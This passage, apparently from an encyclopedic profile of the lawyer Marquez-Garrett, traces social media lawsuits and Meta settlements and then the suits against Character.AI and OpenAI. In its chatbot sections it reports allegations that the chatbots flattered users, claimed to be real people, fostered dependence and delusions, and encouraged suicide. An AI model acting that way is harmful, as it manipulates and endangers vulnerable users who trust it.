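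This reasoning helps some of Marquez-Garrett's arguments much more than others. It helps with notifications, because one sent at two in the morning wakes a child whatever it is about. The Edens example is different because the complaint is that TikTok chose sad videos over uplifting ones, which a jury that had to ignore content could hardly consider. Marquez-Garrett also criticises Meta for leaving up copies of a harmful video after Toney Roberts, Englyn's father, got one taken down. That criticism may be fair, but Section 230 protects a publisher's decisions about which posts to remove. Even if K.G.M. wins on appeal, cases like these could still fail.

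### New Mexico and the Meta settlement

A day before the K.G.M. verdict, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for endangering children and misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms. The New Mexico Department of Justice brought the case under the state's consumer protection law. The money was a civil penalty rather than compensation for an injured child, so the state did not have to prove what had made a particular child ill. Marquez-Garrett's biography lists no role in the case.

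In May, Meta settled another case, which was due for trial in federal court in Oakland on 12 June. Claims Journal (2026) noted that the settlement spared Zuckerberg and Mosseri from testifying. On 18 August, the same court began a trial of claims by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, four of the 29 states that had sued Meta together in 2023. Both men were due to testify. The states' attorneys general led this litigation, and Covington & Burling represented Meta at trial. Marquez-Garrett, who represents families, had no reported role.

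The trial ended on 26 August 2026, when Meta and the states announced a settlement and Gonzalez Rogers approved it. News reports valued it at between $16.8 billion and $18 billion. Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas* gives the most useful figures, a minimum of $12.1 billion for the multistate group and a maximum of $17.1 billion. Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, write that Meta's figure of $18 billion apparently includes a large award for Texas.

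The states get the roughly $5 billion between the minimum and the maximum only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety features and together pay the same amount. Neither company is a party to the lawsuit, and the judge questioned whether this would happen. The guaranteed $12.1 billion, spread over ten years, comes to about 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue each year. Bergman has argued that lawsuits make products safer by making dangerous designs unprofitable, and by that standard the payments alone look modest.

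The changes to the apps may matter more. Meta must cut teenagers off after two hours a day and lock them out overnight, according to PPC Land (2026). Daily Journal reports that teen accounts will also hide like and view counts unless a parent changes the setting. Hiding the counts is close to what Marquez-Garrett wanted from Project Daisy, though state lawyers obtained the change.

Families can continue their lawsuits, but they will still have to prove their own cases. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that the settlement does not release claims by individuals or schools, but Meta admits no wrongdoing and private parties cannot sue to enforce the terms. Because Meta agreed to the limits, no court had to decide whether a government could impose them without violating free speech rights. Davy (2026), in *Meta's $17B Child Safety Deal Puts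 Heat On Congress To Act*, notes that NetChoice, a trade group to which Meta belongs, is challenging similar state laws under the First Amendment.

### Campaigning outside court

Marquez-Garrett has also pressed for new laws. They spoke at a roundtable held by Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee on "the Dangers of Big Tech and the Fentanyl Poisoning Crisis". The firm has brought cases against Snap over fentanyl deaths. In interviews, Marquez-Garrett has argued that Snapchat's cartoon photo filters teach small children to trust the app, and that once the children are older, strangers start contacting them through it.

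Their main legislative cause is the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a duty of care to protect minors from certain harms. Some LGBTQ groups objected that hostile officials could use the duty against material that helps LGBTQ teenagers, and that nervous platforms might remove it before anyone sued. Marquez-Garrett, a former committee chair in the Washington State Bar Association's LGBT law section, responded on 5 September 2023 with an article in the *Los Angeles Blade*, an LGBTQ newspaper, headlined *The (Revised) Kids Online Safety Act protects LGBTQ+ Youth*.

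They returned to the subject in February 2026 with the story of a young person who searched Instagram for gay pride. Half the results were about pride, and the other half came from the Westboro Baptist Church, which told the user they were going to hell. The story is a good reason to think that the current apps serve LGBTQ teenagers badly, but it does not address the worry about who would enforce the law. The Senate passed the bill in 2024 with three votes against, but the House had not passed the duty of care by August 2026, according to Cook (2026), in *San Antonio mother urges Congress to strengthen Kids Online Safety Act*.

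Marquez-Garrett sits on the board of Fairplay, a watchdog on children's media and marketing, and on the advisory board of the Phone-Free Schools Movement. Marquez-Garrett reached a wider audience through *Can't Look Away*, an April 2025 documentary. Matthew O'Neill and Perri Peltz directed it, drawing on Olivia Carville's reporting for Bloomberg News. The film follows lawyers suing Meta, TikTok and Snap, and includes Englyn Roberts's parents. O'Neill said the filmmakers released it through Jolt, an independent service, because powerful companies may not like films about them.

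The film was a finalist in the Online Journalism Awards, where its makers wrote that they had "visualized the causal links between platform design and harm". The lawyers in the film had not yet proved such links to any jury.

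## The cases against Character.AI and OpenAI, 2024 to 2026

In October 2024 the Social Media Victims Law Center extended its design argument to AI chatbots. It joined the Tech Justice Law Project, a litigation and advocacy group that Meetali Jain directs, in suing Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* dates the case to 23 October. The client was Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February.

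Character.AI is an app on which people chat with computer-generated characters. It was rated for ages 12 and up until August 2024. In *Order* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's allegations, which she had to treat as true for that ruling. Garcia alleges that Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He quit his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters, with whom he felt he had fallen in love. He was messaging that character moments before he died.

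A therapist who did not know about Character.AI diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder and blamed social media. Garcia can reasonably say that the therapist lacked the most important fact, but a defence lawyer could still use the diagnosis to argue that something other than Character.AI had made him ill.

### From Section 230 to the First Amendment

Jain told Fortune (2025) that chatbots for minors are "like social media on steroids", and much of the Garcia suit resembles the firm's complaints against Meta and Snap. Garcia alleges that Character.AI built a dangerous product, failed to warn parents and did not check users' ages.

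The main legal difference is that Character.AI's own model writes the replies, which makes Section 230 a much weaker defence. The company might still try to use it, because users can create characters by supplying a name and a description. In a statement quoted by Fortune, the company stresses that its characters are "user-created" and meant as entertainment, and that they come with prominent disclaimers. Garcia alleges that even these characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway's ruling does not discuss Section 230.

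The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim, because the characters' words were speech that users had a right to receive. If that argument succeeds, it protects a company even for words its own system generated, and Congress could not repeal that protection the way it could repeal Section 230.

### Judge Conway's ruling

On 20 May 2025 Conway let nearly all of the case continue. She first had to decide whether Character.AI was a product, since Florida's strict liability law applies only to products. Courts generally do not count ideas or words as products, and one had refused to do so for *Dungeons & Dragons* books. But a Florida trial judge had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff blamed its design for distracting a driver. Conway also noted that courts were split, citing on one side a 2023 ruling in the federal social media litigation that had compared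 some of the apps' functions to physical goods.

Conway ruled that Character.AI is a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not to the extent that they arise from ideas or expressions within it. She treated the characters' human mannerisms as part of the design, as well as the lack of age checks, a way to report problems and a filter for indecent content.

This line will be hard to apply. Garcia alleges that the characters stutter, write "Uhm" and insist that they are real people, but they do all of this through words on a screen. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects", but a plaintiff could say the same of almost any harmful conversation. The jury in the K.G.M. trial over Instagram and YouTube had to disregard content, which a jury could hardly do with a chatbot because there is little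 else to consider.

On the First Amendment, Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. That spared it from having to say who the speaker was. The defendants compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, both of which have First Amendment protection. Conway found the comparisons undeveloped, and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind chatbots.)

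Conway wrote that speech has to be expressive. She relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a case about how platforms choose which posts to show. Barrett had asked, without answering, whether a human being makes an expressive choice when a platform tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the judgment to the tool. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like the AI tool's decisions than a human editor's choices, and said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that it was speech.

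Conway left open whether the chatbot's words were speech, though both sides have tended to make her ruling sound more final. Tech Justice Law, the current name of Jain's group, describes the ruling as a finding, at the motion to dismiss stage, that chatbot output lacks the human intent necessary for speech. But Conway agreed with the defendants that the intent requirement Garcia's lawyers proposed comes from a test for conduct, such as burning a flag.

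*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech group FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis "cursory" and points out that the First Amendment has defeated similar claims against other media for decades. The criticism is fairly persuasive. People plainly get ideas from chatbots, and Conway said little about why a listener's rights should depend on how a sentence was produced. In her defence, the companies had offered her analogies without much argument, and no higher court had settled the question. FIRE also notes that a defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, so no appeals court reviewed it before the case moved on. A trial judge's order does not bind other judges.

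The court dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for this claim, and the conduct must be aimed at the plaintiff or happen in front of her. Sewell's conversations with the characters took place on a screen, and his mother, the plaintiff, did not know about them.

The other claims survived, including failure to warn, deceptive business practices, and a negligence claim based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online for children under 16. The last claim survived partly because neither side had properly argued whether the messages counted as simulated sexual activity, so it may not have lasted.

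### Google and the founders

Garcia sued Google because Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked there on an earlier chatbot. Google had declined to release that chatbot, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left in 2021. In August 2024, Google rehired them and licensed Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. Google's representatives have said the company was not involved in developing Character.AI's products, according to Fortune (2025).

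Garcia alleges that the founders first built the underlying model at Google and that the app could not have run without Google's computing equipment. Conway held that these allegations, if true, were enough to treat Google as the maker of a component part. She also let Garcia argue that Google had knowingly helped distribute a defective product, because its own researchers had studied the dangers of such models. The ruling matters for later plaintiffs because Google can pay a large judgment that a start-up may not be able to pay.

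The founders argued that a court's power over a company does not automatically extend to its owners, a defence Marquez-Garrett had recommended to mortgage lenders more than a decade earlier. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply, but argued that the founders and the company were legally the same. Conway gave the lawyers time to look for evidence of that and let the founders raise the defence again 90 days later.

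In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman expected the ruling to encourage more suits. He thought such early wins might be giving plaintiffs false hope, or that the suits might eventually destroy the AI industry.

### More families and a settlement

Two Texas families had already sued Character.AI over the treatment of two young people, aged 11 and 17. In September 2025 the firm filed three more suits against the company. Marquez-Garrett discussed them on Scrolling 2 Death, a podcast for parents, in *An Alarming Threat to Kids* (2025). By November the firm had cases in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

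In January 2026 Character.AI and Google settled with the families before any case went to trial. The terms are undisclosed, but the settlement came with a joint statement on safety. Conway therefore never had to decide, on fuller evidence, whether the characters' words were speech.

Marquez-Garrett said the point of the K.G.M. trial was to make evidence public. By that standard, the Character.AI settlement achieved much less than a trial might have, though the families may well have had good reasons to accept it. The settlement also left OpenAI as the firm's main opponent over chatbots.

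### Seven suits against OpenAI

Tech Justice Law and the firm Edelson brought the first death case against OpenAI in August 2025, on behalf of the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16. On 6 November, Marquez-Garrett's firm and Tech Justice Law filed seven suits in California state courts. The Lanier Law Firm joined them in the Shamblin case. The list below comes from a petition that accompanies the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026).

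| Case | Person allegedly harmed | Age | Outcome | County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shamblin | Zane Shamblin | 23 | Died | Los Angeles |
| Fox | Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Died | Los Angeles |
| Madden | Hannah Madden | 32 | Survived | Los Angeles |
| Brooks | Allan Brooks | 48 | Survived | Los Angeles |
| Lacey | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Died | San Francisco |
| Enneking | Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Died | San Francisco |
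| Irwin | Jacob Irwin | 30 | Survived | San Francisco |

The petition is also the best evidence of Marquez-Garrett's role. They are listed first in its signature block, ahead of Bergman and Jain, and they filed a supporting declaration. Marquez-Garrett may be listed first partly because they have a California licence, which Bergman lacks, but the order still suggests a leading role that press coverage can miss. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *‘Social media on steroids’* (2026) presents Jain as the lawyer behind the first wrongful death cases against generative AI companies, which is reasonable because her group worked on both Garcia and Raine.

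Six of the seven people were adults, a big change for a firm that had built its practice on representing injured children. Some of the firm's usual arguments are less useful in adults' cases. Age checks, for example, would not have kept a 48-year-old off ChatGPT. The lawyers argue instead that the product is dangerous to vulnerable people of any age and can lead users into delusions.

The plaintiffs state in their petition that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users". The footnotes are weak support for so strong a claim. One source is a study of using chatbots to ease the psychological burden on young cancer patients. Another is a 2021 review of brain imaging in schizophrenia, published before ChatGPT existed. The plaintiffs also cite a more relevant 2023 paper on chatbots and mental health. They will need much better expert evidence at trial, and in the petition they anticipate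 disputes over it.

The petition also describes the cases in nearly identical terms. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder" to all seven people, and lists wrongful death among the claims of Madden and Irwin, who are both alive. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, calls the petition a "partisan presentation", as any such motion would be. The lawyers were trying to persuade a judge that the cases belonged together, so they had a reason to play down the differences.

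The legal claims closely follow those in the Rodriguez complaint against Meta and Snap. The four death cases add California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblin case adds manslaughter. These additions are hard to reconcile with Garcia, where her lawyers argued that a chatbot's words lack the intent that makes something speech. Now they need to show that someone acted deliberately. They could answer that OpenAI's design decisions were deliberate even if no person chose the words, but making a design decision is quite different from encouraging a particular person to die.

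### The Lacey case and ChatGPT's memory

Cedric Lacey sued over the death by suicide of his son Amaurie, the only minor among the seven. The Social Media Victims Law Center says the suit alleges that ChatGPT gave harmful responses during conversations about a crisis. According to the petition, Lacey and the other plaintiffs also object to ChatGPT's memory.

ChatGPT can carry details from one conversation into later ones. The plaintiffs allege that this memory "stockpiled intimate personal details" and, along with flattery, human mannerisms and constant availability, made people psychologically dependent. They say their claims all involve GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT was using, and harm that arose in or after April 2025.

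ChatGPT's memory feature is a good target for a design claim because OpenAI chose to build it and could turn it off for teenagers without banning any subject, much as Instagram could hide follower lists without removing any posts. But a stored detail harms nobody until the chatbot uses it in words. On Conway's reasoning, an allegation about memory is probably safer than one about harmful replies, but a jury would hear about both together.

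Memory also affects what OpenAI could have known. The petition alleges that ChatGPT often fails to recognise acute distress, and a program that remembers earlier conversations has more information for recognising it. The plaintiffs could therefore argue both that ChatGPT remembered too much and that it made too little use of what it remembered to keep users safe. Both arguments can be right, but they require different fixes.

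In September 2025, before Lacey sued, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent turn off memory on a teenager's linked account. That makes it hard to call the alternative design impractical, although the control protects only children whose parents know about it and use it. In its answer to the Raine suit that November, OpenAI denied responsibility, blamed misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

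Chat logs make that kind of defence possible. They contain both sides of a conversation, unlike the account data in a social media case, so they are better evidence for whichever party they support. According to the petition, discovery is expected to include terabytes of electronic records and interviews under oath with at least 20 company staff, so Marquez-Garrett's background in electronic discovery is at least as useful here as it was against Meta.

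The firm's summary of a WIRED profile of Marquez-Garrett says the OpenAI suits treat AI tools as products, "not merely neutral platforms". That contrast suits the social media cases better, because OpenAI can hardly claim to be a neutral platform for sentences its own model writes. Its better argument is that a conversation is speech or a service rather than a product, and the petition predicted that OpenAI would raise the First Amendment in every case.

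### One court in San Francisco

On 14 November 2025 Marquez-Garrett and their co-counsel asked California's courts to put the seven suits and the Raine case before one judge. This procedure, a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, is the state's rough equivalent of federal multidistrict litigation. They argued that it would prevent conflicting rulings and might make a settlement easier.

OpenAI supported the request, but two other plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. Raine had sued first and may not have wanted to wait for the rest. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California approved coordination of the cases, which by then numbered twelve. He paused them, including any further attempts to have the claims dismissed, until a new judge took over. The Judicial Council then sent them to San Francisco, according to Tech Justice Law's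 *Case Update*.

Coordination in California state court does not control cases in other courts. Daily Journal (2026) reported that Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in San Francisco, refused in April to pause a suit that another firm had brought for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg. That suit concerns Soelberg's suicide, while a state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to his killing of his mother. A federal court could therefore rule on some of Marquez-Garrett's main arguments before the state court does.

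Part of OpenAI's likely defence appears in its arguments in a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is weaker when the person who died was the user and had told ChatGPT they wanted to die. In Garcia, Conway found that releasing a product with a generally foreseeable risk was enough to create a duty under Florida law, though California's courts need not agree.

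On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly for allegedly making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed new private suits the same day. Bernard and Hendrix count four, while the group's own announcement covers three (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

One of these suits concerns the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone with his character was bound to suffer. If a court treats that claim as a complaint about ideas, the case will be among the hardest of these to fit into product liability.

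The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The families did not yet know whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.
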